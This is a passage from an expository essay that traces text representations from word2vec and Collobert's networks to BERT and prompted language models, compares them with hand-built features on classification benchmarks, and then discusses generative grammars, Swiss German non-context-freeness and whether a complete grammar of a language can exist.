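Suppose each value has two numbers, the first related to landscape and the second to money. In a real model the positions have no such labels. The value of "river" is [4, 0] and the value of "bank" is [1, 1]. The result is 0.88 × [4, 0] + 0.12 × [1, 1], or about [3.64, 0.12]. In "savings bank", let "savings" get the same score of 2 and have the value [0, 4]. The result is then [0.12, 3.64].

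The network adds this result to the existing vector for "bank". If that vector was [1, 1], it becomes [4.64, 1.12] after "river" and [1.12, 4.64] after "savings", so the same token now has a different vector in each context. The weights that produce the queries and keys determine how strongly "bank" attends to "river". The network learned those weights in training, without anyone writing a rule that "river" matters to "bank".

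### Many steps, one training signal

A transformer does this many times. In Vaswani and colleagues' standard model, each attention layer has eight *heads*, separate attention calculations with their own queries, keys and values, so a token can draw on different words for different purposes. After attention, each token's vector passes through a small network of 2,048 neurons. The model repeats these two steps in six layers, and current models have many more.

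The neurons can build combinations such as "not bad", which the designer of a log-linear model had to add by hand. Suppose attention has copied information about "not" into the vector for "bad". A neuron can add 1 for "not" and 1 for "bad", subtract 1, and replace any negative total with 0. Its output is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. Training can produce such a neuron without anyone specifying the combination. A later layer can then copy the combined information into the vector for "film" in *not a bad film*.

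Karkada and colleagues observed the effect of context in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. When they gave the model only the word "May", the word's vector stayed off the circle of months in every layer, but when they gave it "The month of the year is May", this distortion faded as the vector passed through the layers.

All these weights are learned from examples with known answers. Vaswani and colleagues used translations, including 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. A language model needs only plain text, because it learns by predicting the next token. A passage of 1,000 tokens provides 999 such predictions. At each position, the model uses the final vector to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A mask blocks attention to later tokens so that the model can't copy the answer. *Backpropagation*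 then works backwards from the error through every layer and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Training uses these calculations to adjust the neurons, the queries and keys, and the embeddings at the bottom.

A text model can learn to distinguish word senses without a dictionary. After *We sat on the river bank and watched the*, "ducks" is a more likely next word than "shares". A model that carries information from "river" forward will predict better here, so training favours weights that carry it.

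The proof that word2vec compresses a table of word pairs does not extend to a transformer, which takes in word order and long stretches of text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to a simplified form of next-token prediction. Karkada and colleagues found that their predictions from word pairs also matched the circle of months in Gemma, but they have no theory yet of how context removes the distortion of "May". A transformer still gets its information from the same source as word2vec, because during this stage of training it can learn only from which tokens follow which contexts.

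### From word2vec to prompting

Learned word vectors are older than word2vec. Mikolov and colleagues trace them back to work by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues removed the hidden layer that made earlier networks slow, which let them learn vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. An engineer could download the finished vectors and use them in place of some hand-made features, but still had to build a classifier and train it on labelled reviews to sort film reviews.

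Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington presented ELMo in early 2018. It replaced the fixed vectors with ones that depended on the surrounding text. ELMo predated the general switch to transformers and used recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time. One network predicted the next word, and the other read from right to left and predicted the previous word. Their internal vectors were then fed into a separate system for each task.

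Google's BERT followed in October 2018. It was a transformer trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the context on both sides. To adapt it to a task such as classifying film reviews, engineers added a small output layer and continued training the whole network on labelled examples, a procedure known as *fine-tuning*. They no longer built a separate system around the pretrained network. One pretrained network could be the starting point for many tasks, but each task still had its own retrained copy.

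In 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that a large enough next-token predictor often didn't need retraining for each task. The user describes the task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model continues the text. Its parameters don't change. The instruction and examples affect the answer through attention, which changes the contextual embeddings of the text that follows. Developers later made such models easier to instruct by training them further on sample answers and people's ratings of answers. This training again relied on human judgements, but to adjust the model generally rather than to provide labels for each task. To sort a review, a user can now ask a question such as "Is this review positive or negative?" and paste the review below it.

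### What the designer still chooses

Designers of these systems make many decisions, some of them much like the old ones. TF-IDF used a formula to reduce the influence of words like "the". Word2vec also uses a formula for this, which skips a word that makes up 5% of the text about 98.6% of the time. Mikolov and colleagues say they chose it heuristically. Such settings can affect performance. When Levy and Goldberg raised the number of noise words per real pair from 1 to 15, word2vec's score on mixed analogies rose from 54% to 62%.

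The larger decisions concern the architecture, the tokeniser, the data and the objective. The architecture includes the number of layers and heads, the length of the vectors and how the model represents word order. Attention alone ignores order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's embedding to mark its position. They also had the model learn these patterns and got nearly identical results.

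The tokeniser and the training data both affect what the model learns. Karkada and colleagues found that Gemma gives similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935, because its tokeniser splits years into single digits and all three end in 3 and 5. The largest difference among Gemma's vectors for American states was between two-token names, such as "New York", and the rest, a distinction unrelated to geography. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, the years lie along a smooth curve with kinks at the two world wars, which many of its articles discuss.

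The objective determines what counts as an error, such as a wrong neighbour, a wrong hidden token or a wrong next token. Within these limits, designers no longer list the properties of a text that the model should use, or decide which to combine. Ratnaparkhi knew before training that his tagger would describe "well-heeled" with fifteen features, and what each one would test. Vaswani and colleagues decided that their standard model would describe each token with 512 numbers, but training determined what those numbers encoded.

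## Where learned representations win and where hand-built features still do

Training a representation does not guarantee that it will beat features chosen by an engineer. Researchers compare the two by scoring both kinds of system on the same task and the same unseen texts. In 2011, learned representations performed roughly as well as good engineered systems. They now perform much better on tasks such as answering questions about a passage, but plain word counts still do about as well on some tasks that depend on topic words or style.

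### One network for four tasks

In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston and colleagues tried to replace the engineered features for four tasks with one general kind of neural network. One task was part-of-speech tagging. The other three were *chunking*, which splits a sentence into short phrases, such as noun phrases; *named entity recognition*, which finds names and sorts them by type; and *semantic role labelling*, which works out who did what to whom. In *John ate the apple*, semantic role labelling should mark John as the eater.

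The network received each word in lower case, a marker for its capital letters and little else. The competing systems used neighbouring tags, suffixes and, for semantic role labelling, six parse trees per sentence. In the table, the tagging scores are percentages of words tagged correctly. The others are F1 scores, which fall when a system labels something wrongly or misses something it should have labelled.

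| | Tagging | Chunking | Names | Semantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled words for training | 912,344 | 211,727 | 203,621 | 950,028 |
| Engineered system | 97.24 | 94.29 | 89.31 | 77.92 |
| Network, labelled text only | 96.37 | 90.33 | 81.47 | 70.99 |
| Network, plus unlabelled text | 97.20 | 93.63 | 88.67 | 74.15 |
| Network, plus hand-built features | 97.29 | 94.32 | 89.59 | 76.06 |

When the network learned only from labelled text, it did worse than the systems with hand-built features on every task. It had to learn 50 numbers for each of 100,000 words, and many of those words occurred only a few times. In one version, the nearest neighbours of "France" included "persuade" and "collation".

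Collobert and colleagues then trained a similar network on 852 million words from Wikipedia and Reuters. It learned to give a real stretch of text a higher score than the same stretch with its middle word replaced. Training took about seven weeks and needed no labels. Afterwards, the words whose vectors were closest to that of "France" included "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". Starting from these vectors, the original network made up more than 90% of its deficit in part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition, but less than half of it in semantic role labelling.

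The last row shows the results after the researchers added back some hand-built features: two-letter word endings for tagging, part-of-speech tags for chunking, a list of 8,000 names for entity recognition and a parse tree for semantic roles. The gains were small, but they put the network slightly ahead on three tasks. Collobert and colleagues suggest that the list of names helped because it included whole phrases. "United Bicycle" might be a name even though neither word looks like one by itself.

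The network still trailed on semantic role labelling, where it used one parse tree and its rival used six. When each used only one tree, the network led by 75.42 to 74.76 on the development data. The rivals were not the highest scorers on record, because Collobert and colleagues left out systems that used extra labelled data, as well as a chunker with an F1 of 95.23. So the network performed nearly on par with these rivals and needed far less design work for each task.

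### The jump to BERT

Unlike the static vectors that Collobert and colleagues carried over from unlabelled text, BERT's vectors depend on context, and the difference is clearest in question answering. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a segment of the passage. Their logistic regression model, built on hand-chosen features, reached an F1 of 51.0%. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported an F1 of 93.2% for *BERT*, compared with 91.2% for people.

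That score came from seven copies of BERT combined, with extra training on another set of questions. A single copy without the extra training got 90.9% on the development data. Other neural systems had already closed most of the gap, and the best scored 91.7%. But BERT needed only two new output vectors for SQuAD, one to score each token as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. BERT set records on eleven tasks with similarly small additions. It raised the best overall score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 72.8 to 80.5.

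Devlin and colleagues also measured how much context contributes. They took two kinds of vector from BERT and fed each to the same small network for finding names. The network's F1 on development data was 91.0 with the vectors that enter BERT's first layer, before any attention, and 96.1 with vectors from the top four layers.

### Guessing a writer's native language

Hand-built features stayed ahead for longer in native language identification, where a system guesses a learner's first language from a text they wrote in English. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* (2024) notes that feature engineering historically beat transformers on this task.

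Vanterpool and Aharodnik (2025), in *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs*, found the same with 163 essays by advanced learners, 84 of them German speakers and 79 Spanish speakers. They all summarised the same four-minute Charlie Chaplin clip, so the topic offered few clues to a writer's native language. The best system used two-word sequences with a *support vector machine*, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. It classified 100% of the final test essays correctly. The same classifier got 93% with sentence embeddings, and GPT-4 averaged 90.4% over three runs.

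However, the final test had only 14 essays. The embeddings made one mistake, and GPT-4 made one or two per run. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the perfect score is 78% to 100%. When Vanterpool and Aharodnik instead split the data into seven parts and tested on each in turn, the two-word sequences scored 90.6%. They did not run this check on the language models. The language models were also old for 2025. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the BERT-type models, the best of which scored 83%, date from 2018 and 2019.

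Newer models have done better on other collections of essays. In *A Comparative Study of Open-Source and Closed-Source Large Language Models* (2024), Ng fine-tuned Google's open model Gemma, which then scored 96.6% on a standard benchmark, ahead of GPT-4 and earlier systems. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025), the large open models Llama-3.3-70B and Kimi-K2 scored about 94 to 97% from a prompt alone.

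Part of that lead may come from what the writers say rather than how they say it. Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, warn that language models often rely on cultural references and personal facts that writers reveal. If an essay describes a childhood in Seville, a model can guess that the writer's first language is Spanish without analyzing the grammar. The Chaplin summaries contain few such hints, so a classifier has to use clues like "yells him", which Vanterpool and Aharodnik trace to the Spanish *le grita*. A feature that counts two-word sequences captures that clue completely.

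### Comparisons from 2026

Film and restaurant reviews are a more typical use of text classification. Thakar, Abu Sheha and Thompson (2026), in *Sentiment Analysis of Yelp Review Dataset*, classified 21,000 reviews as positive, neutral or negative. A support vector machine with TF-IDF features got 76.1% right, and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, got 80.1%. With about 6,300 test reviews, a four-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

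The set-up probably understates RoBERTa's advantage. Thakar and colleagues removed punctuation and common words from every review and joined "not" to the words after it, so that "not good" became "not_good". Joining the words helps a word-count model handle negation, but RoBERTa had learned from ordinary sentences, and the edited reviews no longer looked like them. RoBERTa also read at most 128 tokens of each review. Networks that learned only from the reviews did worse than the word counts. Two scored 74.7% and 73.3%, and three others did no better than guessing.

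In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models. Their word-count system, Naive Bayes, estimates how typical each word or word pair is of each class, and it learned from about 10,000 labelled texts per task. The prompted models in the table saw no labelled examples, while the fine-tuned one learned from labelled texts. All scores are percentages.

| | Amazon reviews, 2 classes | News, 4 topics | Forum posts, 20 topics |
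|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 88.2 | 89.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, prompted | 97.8 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters), prompted | 98.0 | 84.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 97.2 | 93.3 | 76.3 |

Sada and colleagues recommend Naive Bayes wherever labels are available, mainly because it takes little compute. It classified a news item in 0.03 milliseconds, against 42 milliseconds for the fine-tuned model and more than 13 seconds for the prompted 27-billion-parameter one. On accuracy alone, their results favour learned representations, with the fine-tuned model beating the word counts by four to nine points on all three tasks. The prompted models had to infer where the dataset's creators drew the line between, say, business and technology news, and more parameters did not help. Their scores come from only 500 texts per task, so differences of two or three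 points mean little.

Another weakness of the Amazon result is that the models may have trained on those reviews, which have been public for years. On a sentiment task where this was less likely, Naive Bayes beat the prompted 27-billion-parameter model, 81.7% to 73.0%.

No published test seems to compare hand-built features with the strongest current models, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The largest model that Sada and colleagues tested, Kimi-K2, has a trillion parameters but is not at the frontier. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing GPT-5.4. The task was to predict whether students would find a reading or writing question easy, medium or hard. The best system was ConvBERT, a variant of BERT trained on about 1,000 labelled questions, which scored 0.625 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.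 It beat classifiers that could draw on 440 linguistic features. The best prompted model was the older GPT-4.1, at 0.578. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard the questions were. A stronger model may well beat older ones on most tasks, but its greater ability does not give it information about where a particular test designer's students struggle.

### What favours each kind of input

Word counts do well when the answer shows in the choice of words. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) includes a test of whether a classifier can tell if a person or a particular language model wrote a review. The classifier was right 86.7% of the time with word counts, 86.8% with TF-IDF and 86.5% with learned embeddings. "Don't" and "you're" were among the most useful words. In *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library-style classification, TF-IDF ranked first at recognising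 a text's register and third at recognising its subject when compared with embedding models.

Counts also depend on a stable vocabulary, and scores can fall sharply when it changes. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, TF-IDF scored 0.868 and a fine-tuned transformer 0.911 on familiar kinds of text. On text from a new source, they fell to 0.462 and 0.496. The transformer stayed ahead, but its lead did not grow, so learned representations do not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar language.

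How well a learned representation works with little data depends on how it is used. A network that must adjust millions of parameters to 163 essays can easily do worse than a simple classifier. In Sada and colleagues' tests, a small relative of BERT beat word counts on reviews and news once it had about 250 labelled examples, but it never beat them on forum posts. Prompted models have the greatest advantage when labelled data are scarcest. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) used only 400 training texts from the same news collection. TF-IDF scored 80.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, scored 89.7% from a prompt.

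Learned representations have the clearest advantage when the answer depends on more than which words appear. A SQuAD question may use different words from the passage, and the passage may contain several names of the right type. The system has to connect the question to one of them, sometimes across several sentences. A review can praise the food and then complain that the service ruined the evening. A bag of words includes both opinions but not which one outweighs the other. These explanations fit the scores, but none of the tests isolated the effect of paraphrase or length.

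### Combining the two

Combining counts and embeddings can help because they make different mistakes. On the 20-topic forum posts, Zhang and Mo scored 82.16% with TF-IDF. Two kinds of learned embedding did worse on their own, at 70.98% and 76.86%, but adding both to TF-IDF raised the score to about 84.5%. Adding pairs of part-of-speech tags as well brought it to 84.89%, a gain of about 30 of the 7,532 test posts, which is within the range of chance. Adding the tag pairs to TF-IDF without the embeddings slightly lowered the score.

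Sultana and Ahmed (2026), in *Explicit Grammar–Semantic Feature Fusion for Robust Cross-Domain Text Classification*, report larger gains, of 2 to 15%, from adding measures of sentence structure to transformer embeddings. They kept the transformer frozen, so it could not adapt to the task, which may have made the grammatical features more useful.

Another approach is to use each method where it is most efficient. Sada and colleagues used Naive Bayes for the news items it could classify with high confidence and a language model for the remaining 24%. The combination got 89.6% right, compared with 85.6% for Naive Bayes alone and 88.8% for the language model alone on the same items.

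Butler and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the features as ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it contains sports terminology. The model answered the questions for each text, and logistic regression learned a weight for each answer. On a seven-way emotion task, this method scored 41.0%, compared with 38.7% for asking the model directly and 31.3% for TF-IDF, though each test used only about 100 texts. A person can read the ten questions and their weights, but how the model arrives at each answer is as hard to inspect as before.

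### Accuracy and grammar

Higher scores for learned representations are not evidence that language lacks a complete set of rules, though they are sometimes taken that way. None of the systems compared was a grammar. A classifier that counts "yells him" as a sign of a Spanish speaker contains no rule that "yell" needs "at". It could lose to BERT because its designers left out patterns they could have written down, because its weighted sum couldn't combine the patterns they included, or because the patterns it needed can't be written down. The score would look the same in each case.

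The wins for hand-built features are no better evidence that language follows rules. Two-word sequences scored highest on the Chaplin essays, but English grammatical rules plainly span more than two words. The parse tree that helped Collobert and colleagues' network shows only that grammatical structure contained useful information the network had not learned. The parser that produced the tree made mistakes, with an F1 of 91.94 on the smallest phrases, so even a partial and faulty grammar was enough to raise the score. None of the tasks required a system to decide whether a string of words was a sentence.

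## What a complete grammar of a language would be

A classifier assigns a class to any text, even one that no speaker would accept as English. A grammar determines which strings of words are sentences. Chomsky's kind, which linguists call a *generative grammar*, yields all the sentences of a language and no others. It has a finite list of words, a finite list of category symbols such as "noun phrase", a starting symbol, and a finite list of formulas for replacing some symbols with others. A string of words belongs to the language if some series of replacements turns the starting symbol into it.

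A grammar also groups words into phrases, so linguists distinguish its *weak generative capacity*, the set of strings it generates, from its *strong generative capacity*, the set of structures it assigns to them. A complete grammar must generate the right strings and assign them the right structures.

### An infinite language from five rules

In this toy grammar, S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. The arrow means "may become".

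1. S → NP VP
2. VP → sleeps
3. VP → thinks that S
4. NP → Ann
5. NP → Ben

Rules 1, 4 and 2 turn S into "NP VP", then "Ann VP", then *Ann sleeps*. A longer sentence takes six steps:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | NP VP |
| 4 | Ann VP |
| 3 | Ann thinks that S |
| 1 | Ann thinks that NP VP |
| 5 | Ann thinks that Ben VP |
| 2 | Ann thinks that Ben sleeps |

Rule 3 puts a new S inside the sentence, and the other rules can then apply to it. The grammar yields two sentences with one clause, four with two clauses, eight with three, and so on. It still excludes strings such as *Ann that sleeps thinks*. Like the earlier grammar about dogs and cats, this one describes an infinite language with a short list of rules.

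Linguists do not agree that every language is infinite. *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy* sets out the standard view, that for any English expression there is a longer one, but lists Pirahã, Dyirbal and Hixkaryána as languages with finite syntax. Langendoen (2010), in *Just how big are natural languages?*, adds that an infinite grammatical model does not prove that the language it models is infinite. The model may generate sentences that the language does not contain. This disagreement does not affect the argument about rules, because a finite language also has a finite grammar, even if that grammar is only a list of all its sentences.

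### Grammar types and Swiss German

Chomsky and the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger ranked grammars by how much their formulas can do. Each type corresponds to a machine with a certain kind of memory:

| Type of grammar | Memory the machine needs | Example of a pattern it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount | Any number of a's, then any number of b's |
| Context-free | A stack, with access only to the top item | Some a's, then equally many b's |
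| Context-sensitive | Space in proportion to the string | m a's, n b's, m c's, n d's |
| Unrestricted | No limit | Any set of strings that a program can list |

The toy language is infinite, but even a regular grammar can generate it. A machine can read *Ann thinks that Ben thinks that Ann sleeps* without storing who was thinking. A context-free grammar can also match nested pairs, such as brackets, where the last to open is the first to close, but it has trouble with pairs that cross.

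In *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, Shieber (1985) found such pairs in Swiss German. After "Jan says that", speakers can put all the noun phrases before all the verbs. "We helped Hans paint the house" becomes *mer em Hans es huus hälfed aastriiche*, literally "we Hans the house helped paint". Each verb determines the case of its object. "Help" takes the dative, *em Hans*, while "let" takes the accusative, *de Hans*. In "we let the children help Hans paint the house", the order is "the children, Hans, the house, let, help, paint", so lines drawn from each noun phrase to its verb cross.

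Shieber then considers clauses with m copies of "the children" in the accusative, followed by n copies of "Hans" in the dative. These nouns require m copies of "let" followed by n copies of "help". Writing a, b, c and d for these four items gives the pattern aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. A machine with a stack would have to check the c's against the a's, but the b's lie on top of them. Mathematicians had already proved that no context-free grammar generates this pattern. They had also proved that the strings of a context-free language that fit a regular pattern always form a context-free language. The Swiss German clauses that fit one such regular pattern form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, so Swiss German is not context-free.

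Dutch has the same crossing order, but its noun phrases do not show case. The lecture slides *Parsing Beyond CFG* (Kallmeyer and Bladier, 2018) explain that the Dutch strings show little more than equal numbers of nouns and verbs, which a context-free grammar can handle. The Swiss German proof needs no assumptions about meaning or structure, because the case forms are visible in the strings.

The proof depends on speakers' judgements. Shieber asked four speakers about 62 clauses, and they agreed on the vast majority, though Shieber acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment. The proof also assumes that such clauses have no maximum length, but judgements weaken beyond about three levels of embedding. If there were a fixed limit, even a hundred levels, the pattern would be context-free. Shieber replies that the same reasoning would make every language finite. This is a fair reply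 to anyone who wants to keep context-free grammars as a theory of unbounded sentences, but it doesn't prove that the clauses are unbounded.

Even if the proof holds, it rules out only context-free grammars. A slightly stronger device can store the cases of the noun phrases in order and compare them with the verbs in the same order. Portelance and Jasbi report that researchers have converged on "mildly context-sensitive" grammars, which are a little more powerful than context-free ones. Shieber notes that a program can parse the Swiss German clauses in time proportional to their length.

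### Sets of strings that have no grammar

Some sets of strings are beyond every type of grammar. A grammar is a finite text, so one can imagine a list of all possible grammars, with shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. All possible strings can go into a list in the same way. Now define a set D by going down both lists together. The first string is in D only if the first grammar does not generate it, the second string only if the second grammar does not generate it, and so on. The lists might begin like this:

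| | String 1 | String 2 | String 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar 1 generates it | **yes** | no | no |
| Grammar 2 generates it | no | **no** | yes |
| Grammar 3 generates it | yes | yes | **yes** |
| D contains it | no | yes | no |

D differs from the output of every grammar in at least one string, so no grammar generates D. The method comes from Georg Cantor, who used it to prove that every set has more subsets than members. There are as many possible grammars as strings, but more sets of strings than either, and in that sense nearly all sets of strings have no grammar.

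Nothing about English follows from this argument. By the same reasoning, most real numbers have no program that prints their decimal digits one after another, but short programs do this for π and the square root of 2. Proving that English resembles D would require facts about English, not just about how many sets there are.

D also shows that "finite description" needs a careful definition. We can define D briefly and exactly, but no program can list its members. A grammar therefore has to be a finite description that a machine could follow.

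### The case for infinitely long sentences

The linguists D. Terence Langendoen and Paul Postal argued in *The Vastness of Natural Languages* (1984) that no generative grammar of any type can generate every sentence of a natural language. Their premise was that for any collection of two or more sentences in a language, the language also contains a sentence that joins them all with a word like "and".

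The sentences *Ben sleeps*, *I know that Ben sleeps*, *I know that I know that Ben sleeps* and so on form an infinite collection. Each selection of two or more of them, including each infinite selection, can be joined with "and" to make a different sentence. By Cantor's theorem, there are too many selections to fit even in an infinite list, whereas all the sentences a grammar generates do fit in one. Joining the new sentences in the same way gives a still larger collection. Langendoen and Postal concluded that a language is too large even to be a set in the mathematical sense.

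The argument depends on infinitely long sentences. Langendoen and Postal reasoned that because no rule limits the size of a sentence, sentences of every size exist. Hart (2021), in *A critique of The Vastness of Natural Languages by Langendoen and Postal*, objects that leaving out a limit doesn't bring anything into existence. Assuming that sentences of every infinite size exist already assumes that a language is too large to be a set. The whole numbers have no upper limit, but each is finite. Similarly, the toy grammar has no longest sentence, but every derivation ends after finitely many steps. If "and" can join only finitely many sentences at a time, all the results fit into one list and the argument fails.

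The original defence of the premise was simplicity, since the simplest rule for "and" sets no limit on the number of parts it can join. In 2010, Langendoen acknowledged that few linguists had accepted this, because most take every sentence to be finite and see no need for infinitely long ones. He no longer defended the very largest collections of sentences, because speakers have no need for them, and he left open whether languages are finite, infinite but listable, or too large to list.

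### Rules as constraints

The 1984 argument allows one kind of grammar, which states conditions that sentences must meet instead of building them. Such a grammar therefore sets no limit on how many sentences there are or how long they can be. The linguist Pullum defends this approach for other reasons in *Rules of Grammar*.

A reader learns nothing about English from a formula like S → NP VP alone. It doesn't guarantee that every sentence contains a noun phrase, because another formula might allow *Wow!* as a sentence, and a third might delete every noun phrase. Only the whole grammar has consequences for sentences, and those are limited to which strings it generates.

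A *constraint*, by contrast, is a statement that is true or false of a particular sentence's structure. Pullum's examples include "every verb phrase contains a verb" and "a verb comes before a noun phrase that belongs to the same phrase". The first may hold in all languages, but in Turkish the verb comes after the noun phrase. A sentence is fully grammatical if it satisfies every constraint, and other sentences can be more or less close to fully grammatical. George W. Bush's *Is our children learning?* violates only the constraint that a verb agrees with its subject, which helps explain why listeners understood it.

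Constraints can also conflict. English speakers hesitate between *Either I or my brother am responsible*, *is responsible* and *are responsible*. "Am" doesn't fit "my brother", "is" doesn't fit "I", and "are" fits neither. A generative grammar has to accept or reject each version, and either choice hides the conflict. A grammar made of constraints can describe each version as satisfying nearly all the requirements, but not all of them.

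Pullum also points to *The gostak distims the doshes*, which English speakers recognise as English although they don't know what a gostak is. A generative grammar with a fixed word list cannot generate this sentence, but a grammar made of constraints allows it, because no constraint rules out "gostak" as a noun. This example is weaker than the others, because a generative grammar could include a category for unlisted words.

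Pullum's proposal keeps rules in the form of finitely many constraints, each an explicit statement about a category. Anyone who wants a sharply defined language can collect the structures that satisfy every constraint, but such a grammar could describe English fully without defining a set of English sentences. To rank ungrammatical strings, someone would still have to decide whether two small violations are worse than one large one.

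### Four claims about complete grammars

The statement that language has no complete grammar can therefore mean several things:

- (a) No finite description of the language exists.
- (b) A finite description exists, but nobody has written it.
- (c) Any adequate description is too long for a person to read.
- (d) There is no fixed fact to describe, because judgements are graded and usage changes.

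Only claim (a) is about what is possible in principle, and neither the size of languages nor the counting argument establishes it. Claim (b) contradicts (a), and the evidence for it would come from the history of attempts to write grammars. Claim (c) also allows a complete grammar to exist, since a grammar with ten million rules could settle every case and still be useless to a reader.

*Semantics and the Number of English Sentences* (1979) gives an early version of (d). People can keep extending "This is the cat that caught the rat" with clauses like "that stole the cheese", and there is no clear point at which the result stops being English. The article argues that the lack of a cutoff is a bad reason to call the language infinite, because English sentences may form a *fuzzy set*, a set whose members belong to it to different degrees, like the set of tall people.

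Graded membership does not lead to (a), however, because a short formula can describe degrees. For instance, it could give a sentence with one clause a value of 1 and multiply by 0.9 for each further clause. Change over time does not lead to (a) either, since a grammar could be complete for one group of speakers in one year. If speakers of the same dialect disagree at random, or change their minds from day to day, there is no single correct verdict on a sentence, but a grammar can still describe how often they accept it.

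### A language model as a test of claim (a)

A trained language model consists of a finite program and finitely many parameters. It assigns a probability to every string of tokens it can process, including strings nobody has written before. If its probabilities separated grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, the model would be a finite description of the language, so (a) would be false.

They don't, and the toy grammar shows why. Suppose a program uses it to write sentences, flipping a coin to choose between rules. Each clause takes two flips, one for the name and one for the verb phrase, so *Ann sleeps* has a probability of 1 in 4. Now suppose the program mistakenly writes "sleep" for "sleeps" once in a thousand times. *Ann sleep* then has a probability of 1 in 4,000. A correct sentence with six clauses has a probability of about 1 in 4,100, so the ungrammatical *Ann sleep* is more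 probable than any correct sentence that long or longer.

Even if a language model's probabilities were better, no cutoff could separate all the grammatical strings of an infinite language from all the ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most 4,000 strings can have a probability of 1 in 4,000 or more. All the other grammatical sentences must be less probable than *Ann sleep*. Language models give every string a probability above zero, so the same argument applies to every other ungrammatical string.

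Meaning matters as well as length. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string s as a sum:

P(s) = Σ P(m) · P(g | m) · P(s | m, g)

Here m is the message the speaker wants to express, and g records whether the speaker follows the grammar or makes an error. The sum runs over all messages and both values of g. People on Earth rarely have reason to say the grammatical string *The moons emerge*, but a speaker can produce the ungrammatical *The moon emerge* by making one error while expressing a much more common message. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical string the higher probability.

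Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3-70B on several collections of English sentences. They compared raw probabilities and four versions adjusted for factors such as length and word frequency. With the best of these measures, a randomly chosen grammatical string outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models did somewhat better, at about 80%, on pairs such as *The moon emerges* and *The moon emerge*, which express nearly the same message, so the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar. Probabilities therefore contain information about grammaticality, but a person has to choose the right comparison to extract it.

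A model may also represent grammaticality separately from probability. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for such a representation in 25 models. They averaged each model's internal vectors for grammatical sentences and subtracted the average for ungrammatical ones. This gives a direction in the model's vector space, and a new sentence is classified as grammatical if its vector points far enough in that direction. They computed the direction from examples in linguistics publications and tested it on 67 other sets of sentences, each about a particular grammatical pattern. It did clearly better than a control with shuffled labels on nine of the sets for the smallest model and on 63 for the most successful one.

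To check whether this direction only tracked probability, Li and Kim found it again using improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. The direction overlapped a little with other properties, such as how plausible a sentence is. These results are good evidence that the models encode something close to grammaticality, although their judgments still contain many errors.

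A model combined with such a test is a finite program that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each string it can process. Its verdicts define an exact set of strings, but that set is not English, because the program makes mistakes. Someone who believes (a) can reply that every finite program will differ from English somewhere. That reply works only if English has a correct answer wherever the program goes wrong, and if (d) is right, it doesn't always have one. Someone who gives this reply must also explain how speakers make their judgements with finite brains. In Pullum's view, a brain state cannot make a sentence correct or incorrect, so brains cannot be the standard, but this does not support (a).

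Llama 3.1 405B is much weaker evidence against (c). It is a finite description, but nobody can read its parameters as a grammar. Portelance and Jasbi nevertheless count language models as generative models in Chomsky's original sense, with the trained network serving as the grammar of a particular language. Pullum says that chatbots are nothing like generative grammars, and that although they may contain grammars implicitly, no one has made clear how to extract and examine one.

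## What happened when people tried to write complete grammars

When the linguist Edward Sapir wrote in 1921 that "all grammars leak", he meant that no language consistently expresses similar ideas in similar forms, although speakers like to do so and languages have grammar for that reason. English has "books", but also "oxen", "geese" and "sheep". A commenter on Universals Archive's *Universal 996*, an entry in a database of claims about all languages, paraphrases "leak" as being inconsistent "to a certain point". Sapir did think the inconsistency was limited, because languages tend to lose their rarer irregularities over time. People often quote his line to make the broader claim that nobody can write down all the rules of a language.

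Exceptions such as "oxen" and "geese" don't rule out a complete grammar, which can simply list them. Several groups have tried to write one. Their results give an idea of how long a finite description of a language would be and how much work it would take, but they can't settle whether one exists.

### Ten thousand French verbs

In 1979 the French linguist Maurice Gross published the article "On the Failure of Generative Grammar". He complained, among other things, that linguists prized general rules and neglected to test them on individual words. His own group in Paris studied verbs one at a time.

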